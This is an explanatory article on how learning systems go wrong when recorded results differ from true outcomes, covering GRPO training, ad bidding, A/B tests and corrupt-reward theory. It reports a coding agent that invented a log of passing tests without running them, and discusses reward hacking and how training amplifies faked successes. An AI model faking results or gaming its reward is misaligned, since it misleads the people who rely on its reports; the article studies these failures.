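# Learning from corrupted feedback: when a system reinforces strategies that never ran

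## How a system learns from recorded results, and how the record can be wrong

Many computer systems improve by trying something, recording the result, and doing more of whatever was recorded as successful. Website tests work this way, and so does much of the training of language models. The method depends on the record being right. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the developers, describes a case in which the record was wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own program. It should have run tests on a code change, but instead it wrote a log of tests running and passing without running any. The log then became part of the text the agent worked from, and the agent carried on as though its change had passed.

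### Four steps and three gaps

In each turn of a learning loop, a system chooses an action, executes it, measures and records the result, and updates its future behaviour accordingly. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. The logged reward is the recorded score that the system learns from, and the true outcome is what really happened, on the machine or in the world.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of language-model training into sampling, scoring, normalising and updating, with no separate step for execution. This is reasonable for a maths problem, where writing the answer is the whole act. But when an agent runs programs or moves a robot arm, the machinery that carries out its decisions can fail, and often the same machinery reports what happened.

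Training updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, trained its Composer model while customers were using it, turning their responses into rewards and shipping a new version as often as every five hours. Other systems leave the weights alone and keep candidates instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores each working variant of an agent's program in an archive and chooses the parents of later variants roughly in proportion to their scores on a set of test tasks, with a preference for those that have few offspring. The lightest update is a saved note, such as "the tests pass", that the agent reads later. If a result turns out to be false, whoever finds the error can delete a note, or remove a candidate and its descendants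 from the archive, but nothing in the weights shows which result changed which number.

A record can differ from what happened in three ways. The action may never have run, as with the invented test log, and the system then reinforces a strategy that never ran. The action may have run without having the recorded effect. For example, a program passes a message to a mail server, the server replies "accepted" but drops the message, and the log reads "sent". Or the action may have run and had its effect, but the effect was measured incorrectly.

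A verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test suite, a sensor, a person or another model. It produces a false positive when it accepts a failure and a false negative when it rejects a success. False negatives are common in maths, where a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit of four set-ups of widely used maths checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Test suites for code tend to produce false positives instead, accepting wrong programs because they try only some of the possible inputs.

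A record can also mislead when it leaves out examples. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every training example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, a broken request to read a file or run a command. Because a failed task could bring a negative reward and a discarded example brought none, the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

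### A strategy that never runs

Suppose a loop can choose among three strategies. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%. C never runs, because the wrapper code that should launch it and report the result is faulty and always returns "ok". The loop tries each strategy ten times, and say A succeeds exactly six times and B four. From then on, the loop always chooses the strategy with the best recorded average.

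| Strategy | True success rate | Record after ten trials each | Record after 100 further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 40% | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| C | 0% | 10 of 10 | 110 of 110 |

The loop picks C at once, and every later run of C adds another "ok". A's figure stays at 6 of 10 because the loop never tries A again. Over the hundred further rounds, A would have produced about 60 real successes. C produces none, but the log records "ok" every time.

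Trying A more often would correct for ordinary bad luck, but it would not stop the loop from choosing C. If C had not existed and A had scored 3 of 10 by chance, the loop would have settled on B, and a rule that made it try a random strategy every tenth round would in time have corrected A's average. With C present, the same rule only brings A's average closer to its true value of 60%, which is still below C's 100%, and even a strategy that never failed could only tie with C.

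The loop has no measurement of C that bypasses C's wrapper. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that if a learner can read the reward of a state (a situation it can be in) only from inside that state, no other evidence ever contradicts an inflated reading.

The opposite fault, a false negative, does less damage in this example. If C is removed and A's wrapper always returns "failed", the loop falls back on B and loses 20 successes in a hundred rounds, compared with the 60 it lost by choosing C. A false positive leads the loop to the one strategy whose record is wrong, while a false negative leads it to other strategies, whose records are accurate.

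### Noise, corruption and a badly chosen goal

Many recording errors are harmless by comparison. If C is left out again and a faulty sensor flips one result in ten at random, regardless of strategy, A's recorded average settles at 58% (nine tenths of 60 plus one tenth of 40) and B's at 42%. The smaller gap takes more trials to detect, but A still leads. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors also change the speed of learning but not its end point in language-model training, as long as the verifier does better than chance. Gupta and Joshi add that such errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

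Errors in the record can be random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that may depend on whether the model's output is correct, but not on anything else about the output or the task. Systematic error does depend on these other features, so a model can learn to trigger it. Corrupted feedback is logged reward that differs systematically from the true outcome. C's record is an extreme case because the error affects only one strategy.

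For the same reason, the initial share of false records is a poor predictor of the harm. If C is one of a hundred strategies, each tried ten times, and the other ninety-nine are measured perfectly, only 1% of the records are false. The loop then chooses C every time, so all of its new records are false. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar view from the published experiments, where the structure of an error mattered more than its rate.

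A badly chosen goal is a different problem from a wrong record, although the two can look the same from outside. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. The boat did hit the targets, and the game counted them correctly. The mistake was using points as a stand-in for winning. Everitt and colleagues class this too as corrupted reward, since the observed reward differs from what the designers intended. The term reward hacking also covers both problems, because in each the system gains logged reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. But the two need different repairs. The boat's designers have to write a new score, and checking the log would not help them. C's score, one point for a success, needs no change, but someone has to find out whether C ran.

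### Reinforcement learning and the group average

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts its policy towards the attempts that scored well, without being shown the right answer. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which writes by repeatedly choosing a token (a word or piece of a word) according to the probabilities it assigns. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from start to scored result. The update adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of a good rollout become slightly more probable and those of a bad one slightly less.

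A bare score does not settle what counts as good, though. One point is unremarkable on a task the model always solves and remarkable on one it almost never does. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method that came from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets its yardstick by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with one another. Each attempt receives an advantage:

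advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the basic version, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so if an attempt contains sensible reasoning with a faked result at the end, the update strengthens all of it.

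Take a hard programming task and eight attempts. Seven are real attempts that fail. The eighth fakes its test result and the verifier accepts it, so the rewards are seven zeros and a one. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The fake's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.125)/0.33, about +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33, about −0.38. (Software that uses the sample form of the standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026), a paper on a related training method, sets out, arrives at +2.47 and −0.35.)

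The table below gives the figures for other splits. Its last column comes from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the whole update for a task is the group's standard deviation.

| Rewarded attempts out of eight | Advantage of each rewarded attempt | Advantage of each unrewarded attempt | Strength of the whole update |
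|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The single faked success is reinforced so strongly because the seven failures keep the mean reward near zero and, since they all receive the same reward, keep the spread small. Dividing by that small spread enlarges the advantage. For a single success, the advantage equals the square root of the number of other attempts, so it grows with the group. With 64 attempts, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, it would be about 7.9. This is useful when the success is genuine, since a model that solves a hard problem once in eight tries should learn a lot from that try. But the formula uses only the eight rewards, so it gives a faked success the same advantage as a genuine one.

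A group with a single success moves the model less in total than an evenly split group (0.33 against 0.50), but all of the upward push lands on one attempt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to tasks on which nearly every attempt fails or nearly every attempt succeeds, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, without the division. Under Dr. GRPO, the lone fake success still gets a larger push than a success in an even split (+0.875 against +0.5), but the gap is smaller than it is with the division.

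Hard tasks are vulnerable in another way, shown in the table's top row. When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is the normal result on a task the model cannot yet do, so there are no real successes to reinforce alongside the false ones. If the model fakes its result in 2% of attempts, about 15% of groups of eight will contain at least one fake. Only those groups produce any update for that task, and the update reinforces the fake.

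As the fake becomes more common, its advantage shrinks, to +1 when it makes up half the group and to zero when it fills the group. By then the model fakes the result every time and every attempt gets the same reward, so training no longer pushes the model toward faking or away from it. Nothing in the group can correct the habit, much as nothing in the loop's own records could displace C.

Researchers disagree about whether real training goes that far. Some experiments suggest that a trained model only keeps the false successes its starting version already produced, while others suggest that training multiplies them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose in *Wrong the Same Way* that the outcome depends partly on how many tasks accept the same wrong response. Because all tasks share one set of weights, training on a task that rejects the response makes it less likely on the others too, and training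 on a task that accepts it makes it more likely. In their small arithmetic model, a wrong answer persisted better the more tasks accepted it. A great many tasks could accept a made-up log of passing tests.

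## Advertising and website tests in which the chosen version was never shown

A learning loop can go wrong even when no part of it seeks out the error. Some of the clearest examples come from online advertising, where software buys adverts and learns from recorded sales, but the code that records the sales sometimes breaks.

### Bidding on recorded sales

When someone searches on Google, advertisers compete in an automatic auction for space on the results page. Smart Bidding, Google's automated service, sets a new bid for the advertiser in every auction. According to Google's *About Smart Bidding*, it uses signals such as device, location and time of day to predict how likely a click is to lead to a conversion, meaning a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. It bases these predictions on past conversions, which can come from all of the advertiser's campaigns. The record of conversions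 typically comes from a tag, a snippet of code on the order confirmation page that reports a sale when the page loads.

As a simplified example, suppose a shop will pay $20 in advertising for each sale, and 5% of clicks lead to one. A click is then worth $1. If a broken tag misses half the sales, the recorded rate drops to 2.5%, the bid drops to 50 cents, and the shop loses auctions it would have won with a $1 bid. If the tag instead counts each sale 1.5 times on average, the bid rises to $1.50. At that price the shop pays $30 for each real sale, while its log still shows a cost of $20.

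A sale can be counted twice or not at all. A customer who reloads the confirmation page can set off the tag again, and Rooijmans, in *Please don’t make this tracking mistake*, describes an advertising account that logged exactly 1.5 conversions per sale for this reason. The usual fix is to attach the order's unique number to each report so that Google can discard duplicates. In *Use a transaction ID to minimize duplicate conversions*, Google warns that it may count only the first order if a website sends the same number with every order.

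A fault that affects all sales equally pushes every bid in the same direction. A fault that affects only sales made on phones is worse, because it makes phone users look less valuable and the bidder shifts money away from them. This is corrupted feedback in the sense defined earlier, because the error depends on which clicks the system buys.

Repairing the tag corrects new records but leaves the old ones in the bidder's history. An undercount also leads to lower bids, which buy fewer clicks, so accurate records accumulate more slowly. In January 2021, Google introduced data exclusions, which let advertisers tell Smart Bidding which dates to ignore. Google's *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (2021) gives the example of a tag that underreports for three days.

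An exclusion removes clicks and any sales that came from them, so its dates need to account for people who buy days after they click. If reporting failed from 15 to 18 October and customers typically take five days to buy, Google's *About data exclusions* recommends excluding 10 to 18 October. The exclusion should cover at least 90% of the affected clicks. Performance should begin to settle after a few days, but if the fault affected a week or more of clicks, the fluctuations may last for one or two conversion cycles (the usual time from click to sale). Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* adds that bids and spending can still fall for a while after the exclusion.

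The tool also throws away good records from the same dates, and Google advises against using it often or for long. A code sample in Google's developer guide, *data exclusions*, recommends a range of under 14 days. Google also tells advertisers not to remove an exclusion, and generally not to fill in the correct figures afterwards, since that can disturb the bidding again. Someone also has to notice the fault before the tool can help. In *Saving ROAS with Data Exclusions*, Rooijmans used it after a client's site had reported about 40% of sales at roughly 135% of their true value for three days. If those sales were typical, total revenue looked about 14% too high, which an advertiser could easily mistake for a good week.

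### The version assigned and the version delivered

In these cases the advert ran but the count was wrong. A website test can fail one step earlier, when a visitor never sees the version assigned to them. In an A/B test, a site assigns visitors at random to different versions of a page and compares how many buy. Some sites use a bandit algorithm, which sends more and more traffic to the apparent winner. (The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, and each option is called an "arm".) The software records the version it assigned, but the log may not show which version was delivered, meaning the one that appeared on the visitor's screen.

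Say the old page converts 5% of visitors and a new page converts 8%. For 30% of the people assigned to it, the new page fails to load and they see the old page instead. The new page's logged rate is then

0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 5% = 7.1%

The apparent gain is 2.1 points, but only 70% of the group could have contributed to it, so dividing 2.1 by 0.7 recovers the true gain of 3 points. Statisticians call this ratio the Wald estimator, after a 1940 paper by Abraham Wald on fitting straight lines to data with errors in both variables. Researchers later applied it to medical trials, where patients do not always take their assigned treatment. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) applied the idea to bandits.

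The division works only if assignment affects sales solely through the page people see. If a failed load keeps visitors waiting ten seconds before the old page appears, some will leave, and the 5% used in the calculation will be wrong. The 3-point gain also applies only to people for whom the page loads. People with old phones might respond differently, and the test doesn't measure their response.

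With two pages, the better one still ranks first in the faulty log, at 7.1% against 5%. Kallus proves that this holds generally for two arms, as long as nobody systematically gets the opposite of what the algorithm assigned. With a third page, the best one can rank lower. If the 8% page loads for only 30% of its visitors, its logged rate is 5.9%, below that of a mediocre page that converts 6% and always loads. An ordinary bandit then settles on the mediocre page, and more traffic reinforces that choice.

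That is a mistake if an engineer can quickly fix the loading fault, because the site should then want the 8% page. If nobody is going to fix it, the mediocre page does sell more. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) separates the best recommendation under present conditions from the best treatment if the experimenter had full control. In one of its simulations, the best recommendation was worth 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best directly applied treatment was worth 0.90.

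### Twenty pages that never load

Suppose the site tests twenty new pages and none of them ever loads. Each is assigned 1,000 visits, and all 20,000 visitors see the old page, which converts 5% of them. The logged rates still differ by chance. With 1,000 visits, the standard deviation of a page's rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points, and the best of twenty such draws is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest logged rate is therefore expected to be about 6.3%, and the loop selects that page as the winner.

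A significance test gives little protection if the site applies it to each page separately. If each of twenty pages has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Bandits add another problem because they use the data so far to decide how much more to collect. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) includes simulations in which the arms did not differ. The estimated differences were right on average, but the uncertainty intervals missed the truth too often under every adaptive method, though not under equal randomisation.

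More traffic shrinks a lead that came from luck. After another 1,000 visits at 5%, the winner's expected average is about 5.65%, and eventually another page overtakes it. In that respect the case is milder than that of the faulty wrapper that always returned "ok", where the record never fell. But the log never reveals the loading fault. After a million visits recorded for each page, it shows twenty redesigns that all convert at 5%, which looks like good evidence that redesigning the page makes no difference. If the site instead stops after the first round, adopts the winner and happens to fix the loading fault at launch, its customers get a page that has never been tested.

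Dividing by the delivered share cannot help here because the share is zero. A single stray load in 1,000 would be worse, because dividing 1.3 points by 0.001 gives an impossible gain of 1,300 points. Della Penna's algorithm, BRACE, divides only when the link between assignment and delivery is strong enough to measure. Otherwise it returns the full range of possible values. For the twenty pages that range is 0 to 100%, which is correct because the test contains no information about them. Because of this caution, BRACE learned more slowly than less careful methods in Della Penna's easy simulations.

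A test needs more people when the chosen version reaches only some of those assigned to it. In *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Non-Compliance* (Oprescu, Cho and Kallus, 2025), the main part of the estimate's variance grows with one over the square of the share of people whom assignment moves to the new treatment. Other things equal, a page that loads for 70% of its visitors needs about twice as many of them as one that always loads, and a page that loads for 10% needs a hundred times as many.

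### Which page gets the credit

An obvious repair is to credit each sale to the page the visitor saw. This works perfectly for the twenty pages, because all 20,000 visits go to the old page's record and none to the new pages'. It can fail badly when a page is more likely to load for some visitors than for others.

Suppose a new page is exactly as good as the old one but loads only on recent phones. Seven in ten visitors have a recent phone, and they buy 6.2% of the time whichever page they see. The other three in ten buy 2.2% of the time, for an overall average of 5%. The site assigns half of its visitors to each page. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) compares three rules for giving credit, and the table applies them to both examples.

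| Credit goes to | New page, recent phones only | Old page | Twenty pages that never load |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page assigned | 5.0% | 5.0% | Best one logs about 6.3% |
| The page delivered | 6.2% | 4.4% | No data on any of them |
| A page only if assigned and delivered | 6.2% | 5.0% | No data on any of them |

Crediting the delivered page makes a worthless redesign look like a large improvement, because it groups visitors by phone. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* gives a medical example in which healthy, wealthy patients take a harmful treatment whatever the algorithm recommends, so the treatment's average result looks good. Dividing the difference between the assigned groups by 0.7 avoids this error in the phone example, because that difference is zero.

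No single rule performs best in every setting, so Della Penna and colleagues ran all three and had another bandit learn which to use. In simulations based on data from a large stroke trial, this gave 9.2 more survivals than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best method that ignored compliance. In advertising, too, the advert a bandit picks may not be shown. Sales teams' hand-written rules can override the choice, and Stirn and Jebara (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits*, mention downstream systems that suppress the advert.

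All of these methods except plain crediting by assignment require data on what was delivered, and Kallus explicitly assumes that the experimenter always observes this. A site whose code records "new page shown" without checking that the page appeared breaks that assumption. The delivered share then looks like 100%, so dividing by it changes nothing, and each of the twenty pages gets a full set of false records.

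### Counting the visitors

A simpler check is to compare the sizes of the groups. If a site means to split its traffic evenly and one group ends up much smaller, which experimenters call a sample ratio mismatch, something has removed people from that group. With 1,000 visitors, a split of 502 to 498 is unremarkable, but chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 600 to 400 less than once in a billion tests. Microsoft's testing platform runs this check before it shows any results. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the platform reports a mismatch only when the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is below 0.0005.

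*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019), the main study of the problem, draws on more than 25 products at four companies. About 6% of Microsoft's experiments over a year had a mismatch. LinkedIn has reported a rate of about 10% for experiments that analyse only the users who reached the changed feature. Both companies had been working on the causes for years, so rates elsewhere may be higher.

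These errors can arise at any stage, from assigning visitors to analyzing the results. A redirect to the new version can fail, or a crash can destroy the record of a visit. At the news site MSN, a team increased the number of cards in a picture carousel from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. Some users had clicked so much more that a filter classified them as bots and removed them from the data. After the team corrected the filter, the results clearly favored the new carousel.

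Slow pages produce the opposite error. lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a real test meant to split visitors evenly between two versions. The old version had 9,463 recorded visitors and 235 sales (2.48%), and the new one had 7,681 visitors and 193 sales (2.51%), so the new version seemed slightly better. But it took about five seconds longer to load, which affected the tracking. If the missing visitors left without buying, the new version's true rate was 2.04%, about 18% worse than the old one.

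The check would catch pages that never load if the site counts visitors once the new page has loaded, because the new group would be far too small or empty. If the site counts visitors at assignment, the check would miss the failure, since every group has its 1,000 visitors. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) therefore recommends repeating the check at each step between assignment and when the change takes effect, because a mismatch at one of these steps can point to a failed download.

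Two versions of an advert can also reach different kinds of people even when they reach the same number. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) examined 181,890 tests that advertisers ran on Meta's platforms and compared the characteristics of the people who saw each version. In a quarter of the comparisons, the audiences differed significantly at the 5% level, about five times the rate expected by chance. A better result for one advert may therefore be due to who saw it.

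Recent work has extended the head count to harder settings. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) adapts it to business software, where the seller assigns whole customer contracts, each with many users. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a version that experimenters can check continuously while a test runs. The head count is still difficult to apply to bandits, because they change the intended split during the test, and a browser tool that once ran the head count on several commercial platforms never supported them. A site can solve this by logging the probability with which the bandit assigned each visitor to each page. Adding up those probabilities gives the expected size of every group, however often the split has changed.

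## The robot in the shower: a mathematical model of corrupted reward

Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that learns to clean by collecting reward from a sensor. The robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor, which then gives its maximum reading. They use this example to study whether a clever enough learner could work out, from its own records alone, that the shower reading is false. They prove that in general it could not. The learner needs either a second source of evidence or designers who know something about where the errors can be.

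### True reward and observed reward

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem. The process has a set of states S (here, rooms), a set of actions (moving between rooms), and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each state also has a reward between 0 and 1.

A corrupt reward Markov decision process splits that reward in two. The true reward Ṙ(s) is what being in state s is really worth to the designers. A corruption function Cₛ turns it into the observed reward R̂(s), which is all the agent sees:

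R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged in an ordinary room but turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The function can differ between states but doesn't change over time, so the robot observes a reward of 1 every time it visits the shower, and going back to check doesn't help. The model also covers a strategy that never ran. In that case, the state is "has just called the faulty wrapper", the observed reward is 1, and the true reward is 0.

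The model counts regret in true reward. If G(π) is the total true reward that policy π can expect over t steps, then

regret of π = (the highest G that any policy could reach) − G(π)

If a robot stands in a worthless shower for 100 steps when another room is worth 1 per step, its regret is 100, even though it logs a perfect score. Dividing the regret by the number of steps gives the time-averaged regret, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know which of many possible worlds it is in, so Everitt and colleagues judge each policy by its highest regret in any of them.

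### Two negative results

If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same.

A robot has 100 steps to spend in a house with two rooms, and its sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one possible world both readings are right, and in a second both are wrong, with the shower worth 0 and the kitchen 1. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends x steps in the shower, its regret is 100 − x in the first world and x in the second, so in at least one of them its regret is at least 50 out of a possible 100. A robot that ignored its sensor and chose a room by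 coin toss at every step would also have an expected regret of 50 in either world.

Designers usually know more than that, so Everitt and colleagues add some generous assumptions. Some states may be certified safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt. The environment is also easy, in that the agent can reach every state, stay in any of them, and choose from plenty of good ones (for instance, at least half of the uncertified states have a true reward of at least 0.5). These assumptions are still not enough. The table shows a house with five rooms, none certified, of which at most two have faulty readings.

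| Room | Observed reward | True reward if nothing is faulty | True reward if the hall and shower are faulty | True reward if the hall and kitchen are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bedroom | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Living room | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximizes observed reward stays in the shower. If the observed rewards in the hall and shower are faulty, the agent gets a true reward of 0.2 per step when it could have had 1.0 in the hall, so its time-averaged regret is 0.8.

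A more careful agent treats the readings only as evidence. It starts with a probability for every possible world, updates these as it explores, and goes to the room with the highest expected true reward. If it assigns faults a low probability, it also picks the shower. If it considers a fault in the shower likely, it may pick the kitchen, and it then loses the same 0.8 if the hall and kitchen readings are faulty. Whichever room it picks, there is a permitted world in which that room has the lowest true reward and another room has the highest.

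In general, the regret can reach 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states, or 0.999 with a thousand states. (Everitt and colleagues give this form in the published paper, while the longer version counts only the uncertified states.) The result holds for almost any starting beliefs, as long as they leave the agent with a single favourite state once it has seen them all.

These are worst cases. They would be too pessimistic if the faults and the agent's choices were both random, but a reward-seeking agent is drawn to inflated readings, as the loop was drawn to the faulty wrapper.

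### Evidence from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues trace the difficulty to states being self-observing: the only evidence about the shower's reward comes from inside the shower.

The proposed remedy is decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. The robot could stand in the kitchen, where its sensors work, and ask someone whether showering is useful. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary learner reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true values could be (0, 1) if both readings are correct, (0, 0) if the 1 is false, or (1, 1) if the 0 is false. If the agent can instead read both values from each state, and gets (0, 1) both times, the true values must be (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

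For this to work in general, the agent must be able to learn each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at most two can give the wrong reward and the other three agree. An agent that can reach all of these states then learns the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero.

The guarantee depends on the fault being tied to the place where the agent observes, as a short circuit is. A person who is wrong about showers will repeat the mistake in every room, so asking them elsewhere doesn't correct it. Similarly, ten dashboards that all read the faulty wrapper's log count as one observer.

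Everitt and colleagues compare several existing methods on this basis. Careful human evaluations delivered in a safe laboratory can meet the conditions. Stories about how people behave can too, because an agent can hear a story about any situation from almost anywhere. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, because an action mostly gives information about states near the current one. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) later applied the idea to neural-network agents, which ask for feedback on a separately sampled action instead of the one they are taking.

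Comparing a state's reward with those of neighbouring states can sometimes reveal corruption. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the designers can supply a distance between states and that true reward never differs between two states by more than that distance. A corrupt reward then stands out as a spike. Their algorithm sorts the states by how badly each one breaks this rule and discards them, worst first, until it reaches a state that is consistent with all those left. They prove that it finds exactly the corrupt states, provided that each corrupt state breaks the rule more badly with the sound states than any sound state does with the whole set.

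They tested the method on two five-by-five grids. In one, a corner square shows a reward of 11, but its true reward is 6. The squares next to it show 7 and 6, and adjacent squares may differ by at most 1, so the 11 cannot be right. An ordinary learner headed for the false reward on both grids. It recorded 73 points but earned 48. The learner with the detector replaced each suspect reading with the lowest value that its neighbours allowed, and earned 64, the best possible. It needed 1.8 times as many attempts as a learner that saw the true rewards on one grid, and 2.1 times as many on the other.

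Software seldom has such a convenient measure of distance. Changing one character can break a working program, so a sudden jump in score between two similar programs may be genuine.

### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent with no second source of evidence should maximise observed reward less strongly. They take the idea of a quantilising agent from Jessica Taylor. This agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold δ, and stays there.

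Suppose one state in a thousand is corrupt, in an environment that is easy in the sense above. With δ at 0.968, at least about 32 states qualify. The agent has at most a 3% chance of landing on the corrupt one, and any other choice is truly worth at least 0.968. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.94, a regret of about 0.06, when a maximising agent's could be close to 1. A higher threshold would exclude more mediocre states but leave fewer good ones to dilute the bad one. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which guarantees

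time-averaged regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

The guarantee depends on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones. In the five-room house, with two possible faults, the formula gives a bound of 0.86, which is no help because the largest possible loss there is 0.8. Quantilising would also do little for the loop with the faulty wrapper. With a threshold of 0.5, it would be equally likely to choose the strategy that works 60% of the time and the one that never runs.

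The boat-racing game looks more promising. The circling boat scored only about 20% more than a winning one, so a quantilising agent could accept a slightly lower score and choose from many ways to win.

Ordinary exploration randomises over actions instead of states, so it is not a substitute for quantilisation. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to the corrupt state, a random action almost always leads there. A quantilising agent choosing between that state and one good state would pick the good one half the time.

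Everitt and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared quantilisation with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. One version made a random move 10% of the time. The other, softmax, picked actions with probabilities that rose with their estimated value. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

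| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 in every case but earned almost no true reward. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents earned about what they would by picking at random among those four and the one bad tile (four-fifths of 0.9, or 0.72). Individual runs varied enormously, as expected when each run settles on either a good tile or the bad one. With a single goal tile, the formula's recommended threshold of 0.8 did worst of the three thresholds. The formula assumes that good states are plentiful, but most of the grid is nearly worthless.

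The general quantilising agent is also impractical because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy before choosing one. Everitt and colleagues left an efficient version to later work.

Related models have since strengthened the case for limiting optimisation. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose values match people's on all but a certain share of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrongly valued state is enough to make a catastrophe possible under strong optimisation. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The agent values three settings correctly but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. They recommend designs such as quantilisers, although a quantiliser that picked at random between the agent's two favourite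 settings would still cause a crash half the time at this junction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a crude description of the true reward can lead to better outcomes than today's if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

### Adversaries with a budget

A separate line of research treats false rewards as a security problem. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) is motivated by click fraud, such as a bot that repeatedly triggers a competitor's advert without clicking on it to make it look unpopular. The learner plays a bandit with K arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each round, an adversary may alter the rewards, and the size of the largest alteration counts against a total budget.

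An adversary with a small budget can do great damage to an ordinary algorithm. One common method tries every arm in turn and permanently drops any that falls clearly behind. It makes these decisions early, so the adversary can get the best arm dropped by spoiling the first few results.

If the learner knows the budget, it can widen its margin of error to allow for the corruption. With a budget of 20 and 100 trials of an arm, corruption can have shifted the arm's average by at most 0.2, so the learner adds 0.2 to its margin before dropping any arm. For an unknown budget, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm side by side. Each copy gets about half as many rounds as the one before, so it encounters about half as much corruption. The copies with fewer rounds learn more slowly but are more reliable, so they can overrule the faster ones.

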